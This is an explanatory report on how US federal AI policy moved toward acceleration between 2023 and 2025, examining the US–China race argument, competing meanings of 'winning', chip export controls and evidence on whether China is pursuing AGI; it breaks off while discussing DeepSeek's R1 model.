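# The US–China AI Race Argument and the Shift of US Federal AI Policy Toward Acceleration, 2023–2025

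## How US federal AI policy changed between 2023 and 2025

Under President Joe Biden, US federal agencies asked the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) to report on their largest models and let government scientists test them. After President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, agencies began removing requirements, speeding up the construction of data centres and discouraging states from regulating AI. Officials in both administrations justified much of what they did by saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Race framing means treating AI policy as a contest with China that one side wins, and judging each measure by whether it helps the United States stay in front.

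Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Companies and officials define AGI differently, so a claim that it is near means little unless the reader knows whose definition is being used. Estimates of how long AI will take to reach AGI or some other stated level, known as timelines, also vary widely. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the experts he had met held a range of views. Some expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially, with dramatic results well within the decade, while others thought progress had levelled off or soon would. He concluded that the government had to prepare for both possibilities.

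A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the 2023 executive order, Biden set the threshold for reporting at 10^26 operations. A single chip doing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of a leading AI chip that year, would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, while 20,000 of them running together at full speed would need about two months.

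### What each instrument can do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies of the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, and the sitting president can revoke it at any time. It can impose requirements on private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. Biden signed the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), formally Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. It was revoked on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

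Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies did under it, so the White House (2025) followed the repeal with another order requiring senior officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the revoked one. A national security memorandum works much like an executive order. It directs the defence and intelligence agencies, among others, and a later president can replace it.

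Agencies normally regulate companies by publishing a proposed rule, collecting comments and then issuing a final rule. Companies don't have to comply with the proposal. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of very large models to report regularly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. An interim final rule is faster because it takes effect before the agency collects comments. Commerce used this process to restrict chip sales to China in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

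In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body, recommended a government programme to reach AGI. The USCC had no power to start one. Congress sets up such commissions to study a subject and recommend action, and it is free to ignore their recommendations.

Large sums of money have to come from Congress. The last section of Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI makes the whole document "subject to the availability of appropriations", which is standard wording but a real limit. According to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the executive branch could do little to increase funding for a massive build-out of AI infrastructure without new legislation. It could try to find and remove obstacles, but state and local governments controlled many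 of the relevant permits.

Congress is also the only body that can clearly override, or preempt, state law. An agency can sometimes preempt state rules, but only within authority that Congress has given it. A president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state or agencies to attach conditions to grants, but the state's law stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress preempts it.

### China in US policy before 2023

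US policymakers were worried about Chinese AI well before Biden signed the 2023 order. A 2018 defence bill created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose its members, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, wrote in *Letter from the Executive Director* that Congress had asked the commission to maintain the American advantage in AI, a mission that made its members unlikely to conclude that the advantage was unimportant.

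In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission told the government that it "must win" the intensifying AI competition. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, recounts that the commissioners wanted more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The article describes the commission as stacked with industry insiders. The membership list supports this to a fair degree, since it includes Andrew Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle. Both companies sell computing to the government.

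The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, however, rejects the comparison with the race to the moon. The report's chapter on China, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, argues that the United States can compete without ending joint research or cutting off all trade in technology. It proposes "targeted disentanglement" and says that formal talks with Beijing about AI would serve the national interest.

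The competitive side of this thinking first had large practical effects through export controls, which require a licence to sell certain goods to certain countries. In September 2022, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Under the old aim, officials could in principle decide that the lead was big enough, but the new one had no stopping point.

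Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, put the idea into force with the restrictions described in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed licences to send China advanced computing chips, items destined for a supercomputer there, or items for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. For logic chips, "advanced" meant those with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. The bureau would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for multinationals' factories in China. It also extended its controls to some goods made abroad and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories without a licence.

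The bureau cited military concerns, including weapons of mass destruction, faster battlefield decisions and autonomous military systems, as well as surveillance and other human rights abuses. One official also cited China's goal, published in 2017, of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. CSIS reports that some allied governments didn't think these reasons were enough to explain reversing 25 years of trade policy. CSIS believes frontier AI was the larger, mostly unstated reason, and that the administration made this clear only with the memorandum two years later. Sullivan's September speech only partly supports that interpretation. He named AI as one of several computing technologies that mattered, and most of what he said about chips did not depend on it. ChatGPT, which brought frontier models to public attention, was still some weeks from release.

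### The October 2024 memorandum

By October 2024, frontier AI had become the main subject of federal AI policy. Biden's 2023 order had called for a strategy on AI and national security, and on 24 October 2024 he signed that strategy as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An official said in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024) that the president wanted to keep an edge over rivals while building safeguards for the government's own use of AI. The memorandum says the country risks losing ground to "strategic competitors" unless it moves with responsible speed. It doesn't name China, but CSIS had no doubt that China was the most important of these competitors.

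Much of the memorandum aims to speed up the development and use of AI. Biden told agencies to ease the entry of foreign AI specialists, streamline permits for data centres and the power plants that supply them, and protect AI companies from foreign spies. He also told defence and intelligence agencies to buy and use frontier models more quickly. When he presented the memorandum at the National Defense University, Sullivan said that the American lead was "not guaranteed" and that the country could have the best team and still lose by leaving it off the field.

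The same document gave the AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the Commerce Department, the job of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek to test at least two such models before their release, to see whether they could assist cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious behaviour on their own. The testing was voluntary for companies, and the instruction itself was "subject to private sector cooperation".

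Sullivan denied that speed and safety conflicted. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he argued, because people are slow to use systems they do not trust. He added that early railway safety standards had allowed trains to run faster. CSIS adds that officials who do not know which uses of AI are forbidden will avoid it to protect their careers, and that clear rules remove this fear. This plausibly explains how safeguards speed up *adoption* by government offices. It explains much less about whether testing before release speeds up or slows down the companies *developing* the models, the issue on which the two administrations would later differ most sharply.

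Reporters at Axios wrote in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with Biden's top officials came back to China. Transformer quotes this line to support its argument that technology companies talked Washington into a race, but the public record is consistent with it. Sullivan's speeches of 2022 and 2024 both present American technology policy largely as a response to determined competitors. The administration still talked to China despite the rivalry. Sullivan also described a meeting on AI risk between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024, and a United Nations resolution on AI that China had co-sponsored.

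Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, but the memorandum it had called for stood until June 2026, when he rescinded it in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), blamed the old memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The new memorandum promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Like the old one, it tells agencies to adopt frontier models faster, and it also requires testing of the systems they adopt.

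### The main events, October 2023 to December 2025

| Date | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Binds agencies; revocable |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden signs the National Security Memorandum on AI | Binds agencies; replaceable |
| 19 November 2024 | The USCC recommends a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI | Advice to Congress |
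| 14 January 2025 | Biden signs Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure | Binds agencies; revocable |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Takes effect at once |
| 21 January 2025 | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a data centre venture, at the White House | None; a private investment |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders an AI action plan and a review of actions under the revoked order | Binds agencies; revocable |
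| 22 May 2025 | The House passes a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | None without the Senate |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to strike the moratorium | Ends that attempt |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes *America's AI Action Plan* | A policy plan; agencies must act on it |
| 24 November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in science | Binds agencies; revocable |
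| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | Binds agencies; cannot itself void a state law |

These changes came through private money and presidential directives, which a later president can reverse, rather than through new AI statutes. The Senate almost unanimously rejected the one attempt in the table to write the new direction into law.

The change of president did not reverse everything. Kevin Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, notes that Trump fulfilled a campaign promise to repeal the 2023 AI order but left Biden's week-old infrastructure order in place, and suggests that a wish to see the industry grow might explain the difference. Kevin Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that Biden's officials saw a race the country could lead, while Trump's saw one it could win. He adds that the two administrations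 had more in common on substance than their rhetoric suggests.

The word "acceleration" can hide that overlap because it covers three different things: developing more capable models, building the data centres and power supply for them, and getting people and agencies to use them. Biden's officials were already pushing construction and adoption in 2024. What the federal government asked of developers changed more sharply, but much of what it had asked, including the testing in the memorandum, was voluntary. It is therefore not obvious how much the new policy sped anything up, or whether it brought powerful AI closer than it would otherwise have been. A separate question is whether the policy changed who suffers, and who pays, if something goes wrong.

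## What "winning the AI race" means

American officials and executives use "winning the AI race" to mean at least three things: building AGI before China does, getting most of the world to use American chips and models, and putting AI to military use faster than China. The people who have argued most carefully for each goal have fairly definite ideas of victory, though their ideas differ. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article in Foreign Affairs, is therefore a little unfair to them when it says that governments and companies are racing without a clear vision of what "winning" looks like.

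| Goal | Winning | Losing | Would a lead last? | Policies that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI first | Democracies reach AGI, or something beyond it, well before China | China arrives first, or so close behind that nobody can afford caution | Perhaps for good, if AI speeds up its own development | Deny China chips, protect AI companies from spies, build data centres at home |
| Adoption race | Most of the world uses American chips, models and standards, whoever reaches AGI first | Most of the world uses Huawei chips and Chinese models | As long as switching stays expensive | Sell widely, promote exports, lift limits on friendly countries |
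| Military use | American forces put AI into service faster and better than China's | China wins a war, or the United States cannot deter one | Until the other side catches up | Buy commercial AI quickly, deny chips to China's military |

### Reaching AGI before China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest case for getting there first in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His finish line is superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest human scientists, which he expects to follow soon after AGI. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

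1. AI will take over scientific and engineering work, including AI research, on the scale of "billions of automated scientists".
2. These systems could squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade, so being a year or more ahead in AI would mean being decades ahead in weapons.
3. That would be enough to defeat any rival, including one with nuclear weapons.
4. China can compete, because it builds power stations quickly and could steal American methods.
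5. A dictatorship with superintelligence could dominate other countries and make its rule at home permanent.
6. Therefore "the United States must win".

Aschenbrenner supports the third premise with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the lopsided result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

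The example is good evidence that such a lead can decide a conventional war, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. To argue that superintelligence would also defeat a nuclear power, Aschenbrenner has to imagine sensors that find every submarine, swarms of mouse-sized drones and thousands of cheap missile interceptors. These would have to work almost perfectly the first time, since a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities.

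A lead this large would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that whoever held it could permanently dominate every rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in such an advantage the "dominance doctrine" and sets out why its supporters expect the lead to last. Once AI does most AI research, the country with the better system improves it faster, so even a small lead grows. If human researchers or shortages of computing power still limit the pace of research, a rival has time to catch up. The doctrine also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it, since otherwise building it first would not give them the advantage.

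That danger is one reason Aschenbrenner wants a long lead. He thinks a two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a critical point to make its systems safer, but with only two months it would race ahead regardless. He expects any early treaty to fail because a country could gain everything by secretly breaking it. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that China had lost. Until then, he wants AI companies to guard their secrets, build their largest data centres in the United States and work with the military and intelligence agencies.

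A serious objection to this plan is that a country that expects to lose permanently has a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres before that happens. Aschenbrenner himself concedes that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous".

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a version built around an alliance. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called it an "entente strategy", an idea that Transformer traces to a draft from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually, even its adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the offer.

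Amodei claims less than Aschenbrenner about how long the lead would last. He thinks even a temporary advantage would be worth having, and that democracies "may be able" to turn it into a durable one. The best outcome would be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the position they held when the Cold War ended. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole approach in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that it is against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

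By May 2026, Amodei's company had given up the idea that the race has a finish line. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a point after which one side has conclusively won. The paper estimates that American models are at least several months ahead and proposes widening that lead to 12 to 24 months. More computing power lets a company run more experiments and find better methods, so an advantage in chips should also produce an advantage in methods.

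This is easier to defend than a claim about permanent dominance, but like Sullivan's 2022 aim for chips, it has no clear stopping point. The evidence for it is also hard to interpret. Chinese companies have stayed fairly close with far less computing power, which Anthropic attributes to talent, loopholes in the export rules and copying American models' outputs. On that explanation, a narrow gap is a reason to tighten controls, and a wide gap would count as proof that they work. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of treating its beliefs as doctrine and refusing to consider contrary evidence.

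It is hard to tell how many of Biden's officials accepted the argument. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, Washington policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would let whoever got there first dominate. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* lists Jake Sullivan among those who believed this, but in his public remarks in 2024 he left open how fast AI would progress.

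Tarun Chhabra, who had advised Biden's White House on technology, came closer to the full position in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He expected transformative abilities within about three years, and thought a 60 or 70 per cent chance of this was already enough to shape national strategy. "We shouldn't try to make this a close race," he said. This is probably the most defensible form of the case, since it requires only a substantial chance that AGI is near.

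### Getting the world to use American technology

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI until mid-2026, usually defined winning by market share. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) quotes Krishnan as saying "The metric is market share" and reports that he said the race concerned the whole "stack", meaning the chips, the models that run on them and the applications built with those models.

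According to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, Sacks said that the United States would have won if American companies held, say, 80 per cent of the market in five years, and that something would have gone very wrong if Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, held that share instead.

In MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*, Sacks applied the 80 per cent figure to the world's computing power. Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, although Axios points out that Chinese use would be hard to measure. The two measures can give different results. If a company in Brazil runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, the computing power counts toward the American share, but the tokens do so only if they are credited to the chip rather than the model.

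Sacks gave the reasoning to a radio host in December 2025, in an interview published by Hewitt (2025), in *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI*. With a few details from his other remarks, it comes to this:

1. In technology, the biggest ecosystem wins, because developers write software for the platform that most people use.
2. This creates "powerful lock in", so a country that falls behind struggles to catch up.
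3. If American companies don't meet the world's demand, Huawei will, and it will use the money to improve its chips and export them cheaply.
4. Chinese technology would then spread Chinese values.
5. Therefore American companies should supply as much of the world as security allows, while they still have the market largely to themselves.

The premise that users get locked in is strongest for chips. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA software, and Sacks argued that several hundred thousand Chinese AI developers would rather keep using it than start again with Huawei's software. The premise is less convincing for models, because a business can often switch models much more easily than it can rewrite years of software. A lead in models could therefore disappear quickly.

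The 2025 AI Action Plan adopted this view of the race. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, an essay from a consultancy that supports the plan, quotes the plan's prediction that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". The essay argues that the United States must compete on quantity and price as well as performance, and that broad export controls push foreign customers towards other suppliers. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes Huawei building relationships with customers in Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and the Middle East. It adds that the Trump administration set up an American AI Exports Program in line with the plan.

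Many supporters of the adoption race also doubted that AGI was close. Transformer reports that Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks told Hewitt that chatbots were "like a better web search". Both remarks were soon outdated. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could, on its own, find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. In Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, recorded that July, Krishnan acknowledged that the government had felt caught by surprise.

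The case for exports holds even if AGI arrives next year, because foreign customers and technical standards would still matter. The view that the strongest models are ordinary commercial products is harder to defend. Amodei objects to it in a June 2026 essay, arguing that officials are applying a goal from telecommunications and the internet, spreading American technology, when nuclear weapons would be a closer comparison. He writes that a country three years behind in powerful AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

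### Putting AI to military use

The main premise of the military argument is that modern war favours the side that understands what is happening and acts on it first. AI can combine information from satellites and sensors, identify targets and guide large numbers of drones faster than people can. On this argument, the United States must equip its forces with AI before China equips its own. The argument does not depend on AGI or a large share of the world market. American Global Strategies argues that commanders who build a coherent picture of the battlefield faster than their adversaries will have a decisive advantage. Sacks told Hewitt that future wars would be "algorithm wars".

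On this view, winning depends on the AI that soldiers can use. An army with last year's model connected to its drones may beat one whose better model is still waiting for approval. This implies that the government should buy commercial AI faster, spend more on it and train people to use it. Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country which brought new technology into warfare fastest would win. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said the United States had to "dominate". Their claims may well be right, but both men had a financial incentive to make them, because their companies were selling to the Pentagon. Transformer reports that Scale AI received a $249 million deal in 2022 and that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

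No country can win the AI race permanently. American Global Strategies notes that nuclear weapons, precision-guided weapons and cyberattacks each gave a few countries only a temporary advantage. An advantage in AI might be even shorter, because a military can install new software faster than it can build new ships. Anthropic expects a government to be able to deploy some new capabilities in "weeks, not years". Fast deployment helps whoever has the better model, but also a rival that obtains a similar one a few months later.

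Taiwan is the most concrete test of what winning means. At a December 2025 briefing, published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, the military technology specialist Michael Horowitz said that China's army was trying to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027 and regarded AI as an important part of its preparations. An advantage in AGI that arrives in 2030 would come too late for a war in 2027, and so would a dominant position in the world's data centres.

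### Chip exports: one slogan, opposite policies

Many policies that both administrations pursued, such as faster permits for data centres, could help with all three goals. But the goals conflict over chip sales to China, because each chip Nvidia sells to a Chinese company increases both America's share of the market and the computing power that China can use to train models or equip its army.

Starting with the October 2022 export controls, Biden's officials restricted sales both to preserve the American lead and to hold back rival militaries. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of export controls, quotes Sullivan as hoping that controls could eventually degrade adversaries' "battlefield capabilities".

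In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which extended limits on chip exports far beyond China. Close allies could still buy advanced chips fairly freely, but most other countries would face caps on how much computing power they could import. The administration wanted to stop chips reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and among trusted partners. This policy makes sense if the race is to build AGI and whoever controls the biggest clusters of chips is likely to win.

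The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with its main requirements. A spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security told MeriTalk that it was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and would hold back American innovation. Kratsios (2026) complained in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that it had blocked exports and put partners such as India in a second tier. Sacks objected that Biden's officials had treated "diffusion" as a dirty word, and argued that technology companies win by spreading their products widely.

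Sacks objected to the rule's limits on chip sales to other countries, but in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, he accepted that there were good arguments against selling China the most advanced chips. Withdrawing the rule therefore did not have to mean selling more to China.

The administration's position on China then shifted as well. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with Biden's restrictions. Trump's officials blocked its sale to China in April 2025, but in July they told Nvidia that it could resume sales. Whitford's *Sending AI chips to China gives US key market share* (2025) reports that on 16 September Krishnan said the government was allowing such exports for the "very simple" reason that they would increase America's share of the AI market. Krishnan and Amodei both wanted the United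 States to beat China, but Amodei said at a conference that week that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. Sacks told Hewitt that this continued a bipartisan policy of selling China "lagging" chips, and that it would take revenue from Huawei and keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software.

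The claim of continuity is reasonable for the H20, but not for the H200. At the briefing the day after Trump's announcement, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China and exceeded the export limit about ninefold. He did not expect Huawei to have a comparable chip until 2028. Sacks called the H200 a lagging chip because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were better. But if the goal is to keep China from reaching AGI first, the relevant comparison is with the chips China could get without the sale.

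McGuire's second objection applies even if the race is for adoption. He agreed that American technology should dominate worldwide, but by that he meant American models running on American cloud services and chips. Selling chips to Chinese cloud companies to offer Chinese models may strengthen America's competitors. Horowitz added that American sales had not driven out China's own champions in other industries over the past 20 or 30 years.

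Beijing's response also weakened the case for the sale, because the chips could not make China dependent if it did not buy them. By December, Sacks thought China would probably refuse them to protect Huawei. He took this as a sign that Beijing saw the same danger of dependence that he did, and he may be right.

The three goals also don't explain why the government should take a share of the revenue. Axios notes that these payments take cash from the American companies that are supposed to build faster than their Chinese rivals. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that deal-making drives the administration's technology policy more than any theory of competition does.

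Much of the honest disagreement depends on two forecasts, which the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) identifies as how soon transformative AI will arrive and how good China's own chips will be by then. If transformative AI arrives in two or three years, denying China American chips could limit what China can do at the crucial time. If it takes much longer, China may have replaced those chips with its own, and American companies will have lost the customers for nothing.

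In November 2026, the Trump administration moved back towards restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced new controls on the 15th, which took effect on the 19th. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced chips in other countries' data centres without importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.

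The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would stop customers from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. The administration also cited the risk of chips being diverted from the five added countries. Much the same worry lay behind the diffusion rule, which applied the remedy to far more places. In the same announcement, the bureau promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology".

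In October 2025, while defending the softer approach to China, Sacks called himself a "China hawk" who wanted to win the AI race, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). His critics also wanted to win it. Axios calls the race an "all-purpose card" that can support almost any position, and people have used it to argue both for and against selling chips to China. Wanting to win is therefore not enough to decide whether China should get the H200. Anyone who invokes the race has to specify whether winning means building AGI, gaining customers or having a stronger army, and those who mean AGI also need evidence that China is trying to build it.

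## Is China racing to build AGI?

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and their best models are months rather than years behind American ones. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government has made reaching AGI first a national goal. American arguments for racing often treat a strong new model from a Chinese start-up as proof that the government has such a plan. But a start-up could build that model even if the government mainly wanted better factories and hospitals. The government could also want AGI long before any Chinese company was close to building it.

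### What the Chinese government has said and done

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, the strategy that first alarmed many American officials. The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and sought a "first-mover advantage" for China. Under the plan, China would keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time).

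The plan is plainly meant to help China compete, but none of its goals for 2020, 2025 or 2030 is AGI. The closest is a line of research on combining people and machines, in which learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It is one of eight areas of basic theory, alongside swarm intelligence and quantum computing. The State Council also wanted companies to take the lead in choosing which technologies to pursue, which would be unusual in a crash programme.

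The next major document, China's State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), had even less to do with AGI. It set targets for the use of new smart devices and AI agents, which should reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer notes that the document does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

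It does call for faster progress on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which companies need to train frontier models. A commentary in the South China Morning Post reads its attention to basic capabilities as a sign of ambitions well beyond immediate applications. That may be right, but in the passage on clusters officials also ask for computing power that is cheap, easy to use and "accessible to all", as they might for a public utility such as electricity.

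In the Five-Year Plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026, planners encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, and promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document.

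A commenter in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the same Chinese term has been in government AI plans since 2017 and argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is a better translation. If so, the planners may have meant software useful for many tasks. Even in Trivium's translation, "explore" is a weak verb for a national priority. By contrast, the same planners call for "extraordinary measures" to make China technologically self-reliant.

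Observers disagree about how strongly the plan backs AI. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds its tone "remarkably subdued", while Rebecca Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the research institute MERICS shortly before the plan was adopted, describes an "all-in embrace". These descriptions could both be accurate if Beijing is enthusiastic about applying AI but cautious about AGI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes the plan as prioritizing the spread of practical applications across the economy.

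The plan's military part is less cautious. According to the defence publisher Janes, it prioritises moving China's armed forces towards "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and autonomous systems. These documents therefore support concerns about Chinese military AI more strongly than concerns about a state race to AGI.

A crash programme would need computing power, so published plans are only part of the evidence. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, and its companies hold them separately, so the government would probably have to gather many of them into one project to reach AGI first. Transformer reported in spring 2026 that the government had made no concerted move to do so. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke had earlier written in The Wire China that there was no sign of a major investment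 in a Manhattan-type project.

Amadori and colleagues see some signs of growing state interest. They cite the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics, and reports that Beijing had warned leading AI figures not to travel to the United States. Both are worth taking seriously, but general AI and robotics funding can go to many things besides AGI, and a government might protect the people behind any valuable technology.

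Beijing's treatment of chips suggests that reaching AGI first is not its top priority. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) describes Chinese leaders pressing AI companies to use domestic hardware. Chinese chips are slower than Nvidia's best, so a government that cared most about winning a race to AGI would presumably let its companies use the fastest chips they could get. Beijing seems willing to lose some time now to depend less on the United States later, which could be sensible preparation for a long contest.

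### What Chinese companies want

The companies are more open about their ambitions. According to Transformer, the chief executives of the AI developers DeepSeek and Zhipu, and of Alibaba, an internet giant with a large cloud business, have all said they want to pursue AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive made AGI the company's primary objective, and they list Alibaba with Meta among the established companies aiming for superintelligence.

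American companies spend much more on AI than Chinese companies do. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised from investors, including in its stock market flotation, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Zhipu is a start-up and Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses, but the gap across the whole industry is still large. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres to create AGI, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

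One explanation is that many Chinese researchers doubt the usual Silicon Valley view that AGI will come from training language models with more and more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, both argue that true AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. If they are right, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on an approach that will not lead to AGI.

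The other explanation is that Chinese companies would spend more if they could buy the chips. At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "money has never been the problem" and that bans on advanced chips were. Gorman also quoted him as saying that Chinese companies had to use twice the computing power to get the same results.

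If Chinese companies spend less because they doubt that scale leads to AGI, their low spending is evidence that they aren't racing to build it the way American companies are, but if export controls are holding them back, it is evidence only that the controls work. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the available figures can't separate them. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, suggests to Transformer that the two are connected, because betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense anyway for a Chinese lab with fewer chips and less money.

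### How close Chinese models are

On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It performed about as well on mathematics and coding tests as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers could run or modify it.

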